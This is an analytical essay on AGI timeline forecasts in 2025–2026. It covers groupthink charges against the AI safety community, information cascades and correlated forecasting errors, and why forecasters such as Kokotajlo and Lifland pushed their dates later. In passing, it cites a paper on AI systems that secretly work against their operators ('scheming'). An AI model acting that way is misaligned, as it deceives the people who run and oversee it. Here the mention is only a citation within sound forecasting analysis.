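The claim that AGI by the end of 2027 was plausible had wide support. Metaculus users gave it at least a 25% chance, even though their question required the AI to assemble a model car, and Manifold users gave it nearly even odds. In 2023, a year before the first reasoning model, AI researchers in general gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at everything within about four years. Even if the respondents' answers were inconsistent, 10% is too high to count as a dismissal. Someone with Erdil's median would presumably have given a much lower number.

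Far fewer people can be shown to have considered 2027 the most likely single year, because hardly anyone publishes a full probability distribution. The AI 2027 team held roughly this view. Forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus also peaked early. On Manifold, 2026 and 2027 had a combined probability of 33% and 2028 had only 10%, so one of the earlier two years must have been the most likely. On the stricter Metaculus question in February 2025, the first 25% of the probability covered the twenty months to October 2026, and the next 25% covered the following forty-two months. AGI was thus about twice as likely, on average, in a month before October 2026 as in a month between then and the median, and the peak may even have been in 2026.

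The peaks on Metaculus and Manifold don't prove that most of their users thought AGI was most likely to arrive in or near 2027, because a pooled forecast can peak in a year that few of its contributors would pick. If a third of them are sure AGI will come in 2026 or 2027 and the rest scatter their guesses over the following forty years, the combined forecast will peak in 2026 or 2027, even though two-thirds of the group expect AGI later.

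Only a minority had 2027 as their median forecast for AGI. Kokotajlo did until February 2025. *Forecasting AGI* gives its writer's estimate of a better than 50% chance that AGI would arrive between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. The people from laboratories and government who told Ezra Klein to expect AGI in two or three years probably had medians close to 2027 too. People with medians near 2027 included some of the best-placed insiders and some of the most prolific writers, but the typical respondent to AI Digest's survey expected AGI three years later.

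An exchange on LessWrong around the middle of 2025 shows how easily even a participant could miss the longer forecasts. One writer proposed using 2028 as a checkpoint. If things still looked fine by then, people should reconsider whether their fear of AI had more to do with distress than with evidence. Another objected that, according to about 80% of the predictions people had put on record, 2028 would be too soon to tell whether progress was slower than expected. He thought most people he knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period for AGI. The first writer had not known this, and almost everything they heard was about AGI in the next few years.

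The estimate of 2032 to 2037 was one person's impression of his acquaintances, but a later survey supports it. In February 2026, after several well-known forecasters had pushed back their dates, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees by what year AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. They defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer among the 59 people who agreed to share theirs was 2033, and only 22% thought AGI had at least an even chance of arriving by 2030. Several said they would have given earlier dates if the definition had excluded physical work, and one of them put the difference at one to three years.

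One commenter complained that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular set of views, so the results mostly amplified existing voices. Another noted that people who expect AGI to be far away are less likely to become leaders in AI safety. The second kind of selection should make the dates earlier than those of AI experts in general, so it can't explain why the median was as late as 2033. The first could make them earlier or later, because some of the underrepresented groups are among the most alarmed about AI.

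### How 2027 came to stand for the median

A title can include a year but is too short to describe a probability distribution. Someone who had heard only the title and plot of *AI 2027*, and had not read its footnote about the mode, would naturally conclude that its authors expected all of it to happen on schedule. Headlines had already treated Amodei's remark at Davos in much the same way. The dissenting titles used phrases like "multi-decade" and "normal technology", which gave people no rival year to remember.

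Careful summaries could produce the same misreading. The table at the end of 80,000 Hours' review of expert forecasts lists the year by which each group gave a 25% chance of AGI: 2026 for the company leaders, 2027 for Metaculus and about 2029 for the Samotsvety forecasters. The column heading is accurate, but someone who skimmed the years without reading it would have thought that Metaculus expected AGI in 2027, when its median was about four years later.

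Conversation probably did at least as much as headlines to make opinion seem to have converged on 2027. Even people whose median forecast for AGI was in the 2030s had reason to talk mostly about 2027, since an early arrival would leave the least time to prepare. The LessWrong writer who heard almost entirely about the next few years was probably hearing people's worries rather than their median forecasts.

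## The charge of groupthink and the replies to it

Michael Smith, who posts on LessWrong as Valentine, was the writer who had heard almost entirely about AGI in the next few years. He co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on clear thinking, and says he mostly left the surrounding social scene in late 2018. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in mid-2025, he suggested that the community's alarm might come more from its members' distress than from their evidence. Other critics blamed the field's isolation, its funders or its attachment to a single graph. The critics were describing several different processes that people call "groupthink", some of which could mislead even a group of sensible people.

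### What the critics wrote

Valentine's explanation was psychological. He guessed that many very clever people carry a pain from infancy that they can express only by describing the world as horrifying. When they meet, they confirm one another's dread and end up "getting consensus on doom". He compared this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. He predicted that by 2028 people would say timelines were a little longer than they had thought but AGI was still just around the corner. If that happened, he wanted the community to stop and reconsider its focus on doom. He didn't claim to know that any of this was true, and he thought there was a real problem with AI.

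Valentine offered no evidence about anybody's infancy. His prediction is easier to check, but it would also come true in a community of honest forecasters. For example, the invented forecaster's median is the end of 2030, and she gives a 23% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, she has to rule out the early years, and her median moves past 2030 even though nothing has surprised her. She will then say roughly what Valentine predicted. He accepted in the comments that watching for dates to slip would be a slow and noisy way to detect the problem.

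Another LessWrong post, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, accuses people who already expected AGI before 2030 of reading their belief into METR's graph of time horizons. The critic complained that the line had few points on it and that, even at face value, it put month-long tasks between late 2028 and early 2031. Since inventing an important idea can take as long as a PhD, the critic argued, the same line would put AGI between mid-2030 and 2040. An earlier date requires assuming that AI will speed up AI research. The critic thought this was circular, because fast trial and error with today's methods leads to AGI only if those methods were going to lead there anyway. The critic added that nobody else seemed to have made this point, which "raises some questions about our group epistemics".

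Members of the *AI 2027* team replied that they had nearly finished the scenario before METR's paper came out. Kokotajlo said the graph had, if anything, moved him towards a later date and slightly relieved him. The critic conceded that the scenario had been the wrong target. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* also argues that the study does not imply AGI is close, partly because its tasks come from areas where language models are especially good. In 2026 the critic added "It looks like I was wrong!" to the top of the original post. The admission is creditable, but it doesn't show that the group had reasoned well in 2025, because people can copy a right answer as easily as a wrong one.

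*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, focuses more on how the field is organised. It describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, in "an intellectual bubble where groupthink may be mistaken for truth". Its main example is a fashion for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. It also quotes a warning about groupthink from a paper on AI systems that secretly work against the people who run them ("scheming"), but neither example is about AGI dates.

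The article does include one remark about dates, from Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center. He says that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to stand around writing. People who expect AGI soon therefore have a reason to skip academic publication, and they then lose reviewers who might have questioned the date. METR did eventually put its time-horizon paper through peer review. Volunteers did the most thorough public check of the *AI 2027* timelines model, after the scenario had spread.

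On the Effective Altruism Forum, critics described a subculture whose members hyped one another up by predicting AGI in fewer and fewer years. Effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money, funds much of AI safety. In *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, one critic hoped that a crash in AI investment would prompt the kind of soul-searching that followed the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. Soul-searching might do some good, but share prices can fall for reasons unrelated to when AGI will arrive.

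Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) warned in *Stop treating "AGI" as the north-star goal of AI research* of an "illusion of consensus", in which people who all use the word "AGI" appear to share a goal while meaning different things by it. To the extent that forecasters did this, there was less agreement about 2027 to explain than there seemed to be.

The rest of the charge is easier to assess after separating four ways in which a group can come to agree without good evidence.

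| Process | How people come to agree | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure on dissent | Doubters keep quiet, or suffer for speaking | Private forecasts later than public ones; critics who lose work or standing |
| Information cascade | Each person sensibly copies earlier opinions | People who give other people's forecasts as a reason for their own; sudden reversals after modest news |
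| Selection effect | People who already expect AGI soon join, stay or attract attention | Newcomers who arrive with early dates; members whose own dates hardly change |
| Career and funding incentives | Early dates bring jobs, grants or investment | Dates that follow the money; later dates among people with nothing to gain |

### Pressure on dissent

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term "groupthink" in 1972 with a study of disastrous decisions such as the Kennedy administration's approval of the Bay of Pigs invasion. In his account, advisers kept their doubts to themselves, loyal colleagues discouraged objections, and everyone took the silence for agreement. The symptoms he listed include an illusion of unanimity and contemptuous stereotypes of outsiders. He was writing about small committees with a leader and a decision to make. A field of about 1,100 people who argue on public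 websites would be harder to silence.

Critics did publish, often on the community's own sites. The AI Futures Project paid two people who found mistakes in its model. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced readers there to outsiders' attacks on METR's graph, including one by Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Lifland's case also counts against strong pressure to conform. His median for AGI was 2038 when Kokotajlo's was 2027, and he was still one of the five people who wrote *AI 2027*. Neither Valentine nor Transformer names anybody who lost a job or a grant for expecting AGI late.

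There is better evidence for a milder kind of pressure. Valentine asked the community to stop calling other people "normies" and "NPCs" (computer-controlled characters in video games), a habit close to what Janis meant by stereotyping outsiders. A commenter under *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* reported that even long conversations about the weaknesses of current models seldom changed people's belief that AGI was coming soon. The commenter blamed fear rather than bad faith, since it is hard to discuss a date calmly with someone who thinks everybody may die then.

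An illusion of unanimity would also produce a gap much like the one between the dates in the surveys and the dates Valentine kept hearing. But that gap can arise without anyone suppressing dissent, because people who want to prepare for an early arrival of AGI will talk about it most.

Some disagreements do seem to bring people more hostility. At least one effective altruist who opposes slowing AI down has complained of a strong backlash. But that dispute is about policy, not timelines, and a person can expect AGI in 2045 without wanting anyone to build it faster.

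### Copying people who have reasons

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how a group can go wrong without anyone applying pressure, through a process they called an information cascade. For example, the question could be whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2027, with "yes" and "no" equally likely at the start.

Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and each has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. The first person gives the answer her evidence suggests. The second does the same, because if his evidence conflicts with her answer, the two cancel out and he may as well go with his own. If both say "yes", the third person knows of two pieces of evidence for "yes" and has at most one against, so she says "yes" whatever her own evidence suggests.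 The fourth can work out that she would have said "yes" regardless, so he learns nothing from her answer. He is in the same position as she was, so he also says "yes", and so does everyone after him.

The first two people are both right with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with a probability of 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. In the remaining 42% of cases they disagree, and the third person starts again as if she were the first. The chance that the group eventually settles on the wrong answer is therefore

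0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 ≈ 16%

If 21 people vote on their own evidence without hearing one another, the majority is wrong only about 3% of the time. In a cascade, adding people doesn't make the majority more reliable, since a thousand people can say "yes" only because the first two did.

The usual reply to the charge of groupthink is that deference can be rational, and the same numbers support it. A person who follows only her own evidence is right 70% of the time. If she copies two people who agree, she is right about 84% of the time (0.49/0.58). It makes sense for her to copy them, but doing so hides her own evidence from everyone who comes later. Someone who tells a newcomer to AI safety to "think for yourself" is asking her to accept a worse forecast for the benefit of the group.

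She can avoid the dilemma by publishing two dates, one based on her own evidence and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. Publishing her reasons also helps, because readers can then see whether she has added anything. AI safety forecasters share more of their reasoning than forecasters in the model do, often publishing probabilities, arguments and sometimes code. Conversation is probably closer to the model, and so were the hints from laboratory employees that reached journalists in early 2025, because outsiders heard the conclusion but could not see the unreleased systems behind it.

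Secrecy of this kind was already part of the dispute in 2019, when Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". Some of the people she was criticising thought that explaining why AGI was near might help someone build it. In the discussion that followed, one participant suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters could publish their full distribution and say how much of it came from arguments they would not share. Readers would still have to take those arguments on trust, but they would know how much of the forecast depended on them.

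Some people admit that they moved their dates partly because others did. In December 2022 Matthew Barnett, later Erdil's colleague at Epoch AI, explained in *Updating my AI timelines* why he had moved his dates earlier. Most of his reasons concerned AI itself. He had built a model with a median of 2037 for AI that transforms the economy, and he had underrated both the returns to larger training runs and the chance that companies would soon spend $10 billion or more on them. Another reason he gave was that he had seen almost everyone else move towards earlier dates. It was sensible to take this into account and honest to report it, but a reader who counted his move as independent confirmation would have counted some of those other people twice.

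Cascades are also fragile. In the example, all the agreement rests on a lead of two pieces of evidence. If someone publishes contrary evidence as good as any individual's, the lead falls to one, and the next person whose own evidence is contrary will start trusting that evidence again. A group in a cascade should therefore be quick to change its view after fairly minor news.

### Fifty forecasters who count as two

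People who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake if they all rely on the same evidence. Statisticians express this with a correlation, written ρ, between the forecasters' errors. It is 0 if one person's error says nothing about another's and 1 if everybody errs identically. The average of n equally good forecasts is then as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 50 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 50/25.5, or about two.

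| Correlation between errors | 10 forecasters | 50 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent forecasters never rises above 1/ρ, however many people join, so even a modest correlation of 0.1 caps it at ten. Nobody has measured ρ for AGI forecasts, and doing so would take a long series of forecasts with known outcomes, so 0.5 is only an illustration. But ρ seems unlikely to be near zero, because so many forecasters used the same compute trends and the same METR graph.

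METR's graph is the obvious candidate for a shared source of error. *How to game the METR plot* complains that people in AI safety make huge changes to their timelines and research priorities because of it. In 2025 the leading models' time horizons lay between one and four hours, and METR had just 14 tasks of that length. If those 14 were unusually easy or hard for AI, everyone who trusted the graph was wrong in the same direction. In a note that METR (2026) published in January, one of the METR paper's main authors likewise wrote that many people overstated the precision of the measurements and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support.

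Transformer's *Against the METR graph* goes further, calling the benchmark's popularity a sign of how easily flawed research wins "even expert assent" if it lends rigour to a story people already accept. It lists flaws including contrived tasks and a very small sample of human testers drawn from METR's own peers. Some of this is fair, and METR had been open about the artificial tasks. It is less clear that experts liked the graph because it confirmed their beliefs, since it moved Kokotajlo slightly in the other direction.

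Correlated errors also need a different remedy from groupthink. Fifty people who each read METR's paper alone would still err together. More independent thinking wouldn't help them much, but a second measurement using different tasks would. The formula applies to sceptics too. If a thousand economists expect AGI late because they have all studied the same two centuries of economic growth, their forecasts may also be worth only two or three independent ones.

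### Who joins and who gets heard

A field can become more unanimous without anybody in it changing their mind. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 people interested in AI expect AGI by 2030. If 40% of those 200 go to work in AI safety but only 5% of the other 800 do, the field gains 80 people who expect AGI by 2030 and 40 who don't. Two-thirds of the recruits then expect AGI by 2030, compared with one-fifth of the original 1,000.

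Something like this probably happens, because a person who expects AGI in 2027 has a stronger reason to change careers than one who expects it in 2070. The field can also be selective. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and that its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a small research team, told the magazine that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger. Researchers who want to join the Alignment Forum, an offshoot of LessWrong, have to earn the trust of existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. None of these gatekeepers is known to ask applicants when they expect AGI, but people who share friends and reading lists often share forecasts.

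Selection cannot explain why the same person's forecast moved. Lifland's went from 2060 to 2031 in under five years, and he was interested in AI safety throughout. Selection also doesn't explain why people outside the field moved. The ordinary AI researchers in Grace's surveys brought their median forward by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. In 2019 one of Taylor's opponents cited Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as eminent researchers who thought AGI was far away, and by 2025 a newspaper columnist could cite both as people who thought it might be near. These outsiders' shifts are good evidence that something besides the community's internal habits was changing forecasts. They don't show that 2027 is right, since the median in Grace's surveys stayed in the 2040s.

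Selection also happens through attention, perhaps more strongly than through hiring. In the discussion of *Consider chilling out in 2028*, one commenter pointed out that *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* had their own websites, and that *AI 2027* also had elaborate animation and a famous blogger as a co-author. Forecasts of AGI in the 2030s had nothing comparable. The commenter who had told Valentine about the later dates agreed that coverage was biased towards early ones. He defended some of the bias, because a government that wanted to act in time would have to prepare for the early cases first. Another participant replied that early forecasts spread because they are startling, not because they are useful for planning, and that there is no reason to expect the resulting bias to be the right size.

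Both points seem right. The first commenter also said he would be excited to work with people on similar scenarios with later dates.

### Jobs, grants and investment

Taylor's essay was mostly about incentives. She argued that several pressures distorted opinion in favour of early dates. She also mentioned a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected the singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, within about ten years. Executives who sell AI have an obvious reason to say so. One reader objected that most of the people he knew who expected AGI soon worked for nonprofits. Another answered that nonprofits and universities have their own motive, because the public needs their advice more if a new technology is extremely dangerous.

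By 2025 there was much more money involved. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to people and groups working on the transition to transformative AI. Many of the field's training programmes depend on a small circle of donors with similar views. A young researcher might well find it easier to believe what her colleagues, friends and funders believe. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses, so the foundation also funds some criticism of the field it supports.

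Funding could also push forecasts later. *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* accuses the same foundation of having expected AGI too late. The post says that as late as 2020 the foundation's thinking centred on an estimate by its researcher Ajeya Cotra that put AGI about 30 years away, and that such beliefs controlled the money and crowded out better ones. The writer was inviting corrections and had not yet settled the facts. But if the account is roughly right, anyone choosing a date to please the field's largest donor in 2020 would have said 2050, whereas Kokotajlo said 2030 that November.

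A donor's beliefs can make grantees agree with one another without making them expect AGI early. To argue that incentives caused the agreement on 2027, a critic would have to show that funders changed their forecasts first and grantees followed, and none of these texts contains that argument. The case is easier to make about companies, which always gain from investors' excitement. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that OpenAI staff faced a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would become than for claims about its downsides.

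### What moved Lifland and Kokotajlo

Few people have left a dated record of why they changed their minds, but the AI Futures Project published one for its two main forecasters. Lifland's explanations show roughly how much of the change in his views he attributes to other people.

| Lifland's AGI median | When | Reason he gives |
|---|---|---|
| 2060 to 2050 | 2021 to July 2022 | He had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU tests |
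| 2050 to 2038 | July 2022 to January 2024 | He forgets exactly; probably GPT-4, and perhaps further thought about an update by Cotra |
| 2038 to 2035 | January to mid-2024 | He forgets, but at least partly time spent around people with earlier dates |
| 2035 to 2032 | Mid-2024 to December 2024 | Early versions of the timelines model, and high RE-Bench scores |
| 2032 to 2031 | December 2024 to April 2025 | The results of the two published models |

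His median moved by 29 years. He attributes three of those years partly to the people around him, and some of the twelve-year step may also reflect Cotra's opinion. By his account, most of the movement came from test scores, new systems and his own calculations. People are bad at noticing social influence, so its share could be larger than he thinks. The influence he acknowledges came in mid-2024, when he was working on *AI 2027* with a colleague whose median was 2027.

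In April 2025, Lifland forecast a later date for the superhuman coder than either of his models produced, partly because he gave some weight to alternative models and rules of thumb that implied later dates.

Kokotajlo had forecast 2027 since December 2022, well before the year became popular, so he can't have copied the consensus of 2024. He had also shortened his timelines much earlier than most people before that. The project infers from his old Metaculus forecasts that his median was around 2050 in early 2020, and by that November he gave even odds to a "point of no return" by 2030. This is a good defense of him but a weaker defense of his readers, because every cascade starts with somebody who didn't copy. His move from 2029 to 2027 is also hard to interpret. The project's history links it to his joining OpenAI in late 2022, although it also quotes him as saying he joined early that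 year. At the company he could have learned things that outsiders didn't know, but he was also surrounded by people trying to build AGI.

He moved his forecast to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument. His colleagues did influence him, but they did it with an argument, and it moved him away from the year the community was converging on, which is not how groupthink is supposed to work.

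Valentine asked whether the *AI 2027* team had believed in their date or had picked one close enough to frighten people. Kokotajlo replied, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." He now gave even odds of AGI by the end of 2028. He said his dates had lengthened by about a year over the previous year, and that it had been psychologically nice to see them lengthen again after the years from 2020 to 2024. That reaction does not fit Valentine's picture of people transfixed by horror and eager for more of it, at least for one of the most prominent of them.

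### The sceptics' surroundings

People who suspect groupthink might add some years to the community's predicted dates. Lifland tried this in 2021. After discounting for the field's bias, he gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. A year later he found that he and the forecasting crowd had badly underestimated how fast AI would improve at maths problems and exam questions, and he doubled his probability for 2036 to about 20%. He may well have been right that the community was biased, but people can know the direction of a bias without knowing its size, and his correction helped to make his forecast worse.

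People who expected AGI late were just as subject to social influence. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed researchers who worried about existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies language models at Harvard, compared the suspicion to what people feel towards someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young academic among such colleagues would have risked her reputation by saying that AGI was ten years away, but not by saying that it was a hundred years away. Older researchers also remembered the "AI winters", when funders withdrew after earlier promises failed, and had reason to fear another round of hype.

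One reader told Taylor that she could have written an equally compelling essay about the bias towards late dates. She denied it, but her essay did not compare the two biases. Six years later, another participant in the discussion returned to write that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and that the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right about the direction, regardless of their incentives and despite some bad arguments.

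## Forecasters move their dates later (mid-2025 to January 2026)

In the nine months after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AGI later by about two and a half years, and Lifland moved his by about three and a half. The AI Futures Project published both series of forecasts in January 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025) quotes an explanation Kokotajlo posted in August.

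| When | Forecaster | AGI median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | – |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | – |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the April model, and "downlift" |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | Better timelines models, and progress slightly slower than he expected |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | About 2030 | Events running somewhat behind the *AI 2027* story |
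| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | The finished model, which he mostly trusted over his intuition |
| January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 | The finished model, with his own adjustment |

The last change in Lifland's forecast may only reflect how the project plots dates. When a forecaster names only a year, the project plots it as the middle of that year, so "2035" and "January 2035" appear half a year apart on its graph.

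Metaculus forecasters also moved their dates later. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Rob Wiblin (2026), host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that the median on the stricter question moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. He calls this a fair reflection of the mood in the industry. The median had dropped to a low of April 2030 in February 2025, and from there it moved back by more than three and a half years.

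The first cause was the errors that titotal and others had found in the April model. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that correcting them made the model's median date for the superhuman coder more than two years later. Lifland had set his own dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes, but he still moved his AGI median later by two years between April and July. In late June, when his median was about 2032, he gave AGI by 2027 a 15–20% chance.

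### METR's trial with programmers

"Downlift" is the opposite of "uplift", the forecasters' word for how much AI speeds up people's work. Lifland was almost certainly referring to a trial that METR published that July. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

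METR recruited 16 developers who regularly worked on large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid $150 an hour, and the developers recorded their screens and reported their own times. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average.

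| Estimate | Change in working time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | 38% shorter |
| The developers, before starting | 24% shorter |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been tiny, but the result is hard to reconcile with any of the forecasts. The raw difference was 34%, which Becker and colleagues reduced to 19% because the tasks randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder. With AI, the developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and checking the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions.

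These were difficult conditions for an AI tool because the developers knew their code extremely well and much of what they knew was not written down. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from their result, which they consider compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

The trial mattered to forecasters because they had assumed in their models that AI was already speeding up AI research and that this effect would grow. The developers had misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by 39 percentage points, and much of the evidence for a speed-up inside AI companies was also self-reported. In one Anthropic survey, researchers claimed to have more than doubled their productivity.

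That July, Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author on the April forecast, also moved his median for AI that could automate 95% of 2022's remote jobs, from about three years away to about four. He called a new result one of the most important yet for his timelines. FutureSearch quotes him without naming the result, but the timing suggests it was METR's trial.

The finding may have quickly become outdated. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the following February that, with AI, the returning developers took 18% less time and the newcomers 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers disliked working without AI so much that it partly undermined the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which were probably the ones where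 AI helped most. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. It thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

### GPT-5 and Greenblatt's revision

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. People who remembered the December preview of o3 had hoped for another shock, but Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, called the new model "a small step for intelligence". A commenter on *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* thought the iterative update had lengthened many people's timelines.

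In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research lowered his probability that AI research and development would be fully automated by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%. Five of the ten points he removed from the years before 2029 thus moved to the next four years, and the other five moved to 2033 or later. Full automation of AI research and development is a milestone close to the AI Futures Project's SAR.

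He moved his dates later even though AI was improving faster than its historical trend. By his estimate, METR's time horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. But at the start of the year he had thought it quite plausible that companies would scale up reinforcement learning successfully enough for models to reach an eight-hour horizon by August, and the best models were still well short of that. He also suspected that o3 had been a one-time jump and that progress since then had been closer to the old rate.

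Greenblatt expected time horizons to double about every 170 days from then on, which would put month-long tasks at 80% reliability four years away, in mid-2029. Reaching that point by the start of 2028 would require doubling every 96 days, and he gave that a 25% chance. He thought it would take perhaps two more years to get from such tasks to an AI that does all of a company's research engineering, and another three months to a year and a half to automate the rest of the research. The middle values add up to about 2032, consistent with his 45% chance by the start of 2033. Kokotajlo's date was earlier partly because he gave about a 35% chance that shortening doubling times would make horizons grow twice as fast as Greenblatt expected. Greenblatt put that chance at 10–15%.

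When one reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to be cheap rather than the most impressive model it could build, Greenblatt replied that his update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" and that the release had merely prompted him to write it up. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, is also evidence against a stall. According to Wiblin, the best score on the index rose about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was right in the middle of the faster trend.

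Some people kept to the early date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on 31 August that the powerful AI described in *Machines of Loving Grace* was still on track to be buildable by the end of 2026. Mowshowitz quoted him in *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* and argued that GPT-5 had not disproved the view that AGI was imminent, but said he would be very surprised if Clark was right about the date. Greenblatt later put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

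### What reasoning models did not learn

Much of the excitement over o1 and o3 had depended on a guess that training on maths and code would also make AI better at work nobody can check automatically. Wiblin thinks people had reason to expect this, because training models to follow instructions had made them more helpful at nearly everything users asked for. But during 2025 the reasoning models became far better at maths, logic and coding and still couldn't book a flight or organise an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that he had moved his own dates later as a result, because he had seen such generalisation as one path to unexpectedly fast progress.

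Wiblin relies here on an anecdote and everyday failures rather than measurements. By January 2026, many people thought that Claude Opus 4.5 and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, were getting better at working alone. He replies that if so, it is because Anthropic had trained for that directly. This approach would still reach the same result, but more slowly, since a company would have to build training tasks for each new kind of work.

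Wiblin's second technical argument is about the computing power that reasoning models need. These models improved partly because they learned to reason better and partly because companies let them think for longer. Wiblin attributes more than two-thirds of the gain to longer thinking, based on analysis by Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling. Companies could increase thinking time from nothing to a minute, but the world didn't have enough chips to give every question a hundred minutes.

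Companies could not easily make up for this with more reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token it predicts. In reinforcement learning, it may produce hundreds of pages of reasoning and then get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning may be a millionth as compute-efficient as pretraining.

This is a good argument that one source of progress would run down, but costs were also falling very fast. In late 2024 OpenAI spent about $4,500 per puzzle on its best ARC-AGI-1 result, and a year later it could match that score for $11. Wiblin also admits he is not confident in his explanation. Pretraining and then training on human feedback had each reached diminishing returns, and both times the companies found something else to scale up.

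Dwarkesh Patel objected that language models don't learn on the job. A new employee learns from mistakes and is much more useful after six months, but a model doesn't improve with experience in this way, so its usefulness in a job soon levels off. Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, and they made little visible progress on it in 2025. Patel thought its absence helped explain why models were becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines had predicted, but more useful only at the slower rate predicted by people with long timelines.

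Kokotajlo took the objection seriously, naming continual learning and data efficiency (how much a system learns from each example) as the two most plausible limits of current methods. But he doubted that AI needed either to automate AI research. A company could keep retraining its model on what thousands of deployed copies had done, and the model could keep very large files of notes.

On 17 October Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on Patel's podcast that the industry was making many over-optimistic predictions and that useful agents were about ten years away. When Patel asked what would take a decade, he replied, "Actually making it work." The next day he wrote that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI house party, but still optimistic compared with those of people who dismissed AI. FutureSearch, which considered him a better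 advocate of later dates than itself, argued that most leading companies were putting their effort into consumer products, such as OpenAI's Sora video app, instead of speeding up their own research.

Karpathy's judgement carries weight because he had worked on such systems for years, but he was drawing on experience rather than a new result. Ten years sounded sobering in 2025, which shows how much expectations had shortened. Wiblin notes that even Marcus and Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, had cut their estimates from several decades to about ten years.

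### The December 2025 model

At the end of December the AI Futures Project replaced its two April models with a single one, the AI Futures Model. It still extends METR's time-horizon trend to predict when AI will automate coding, but it models the research behind that trend in a different way and continues the simulation to superintelligence. Its results for the period after coding is automated depend mainly on how quickly AI acquires research taste.

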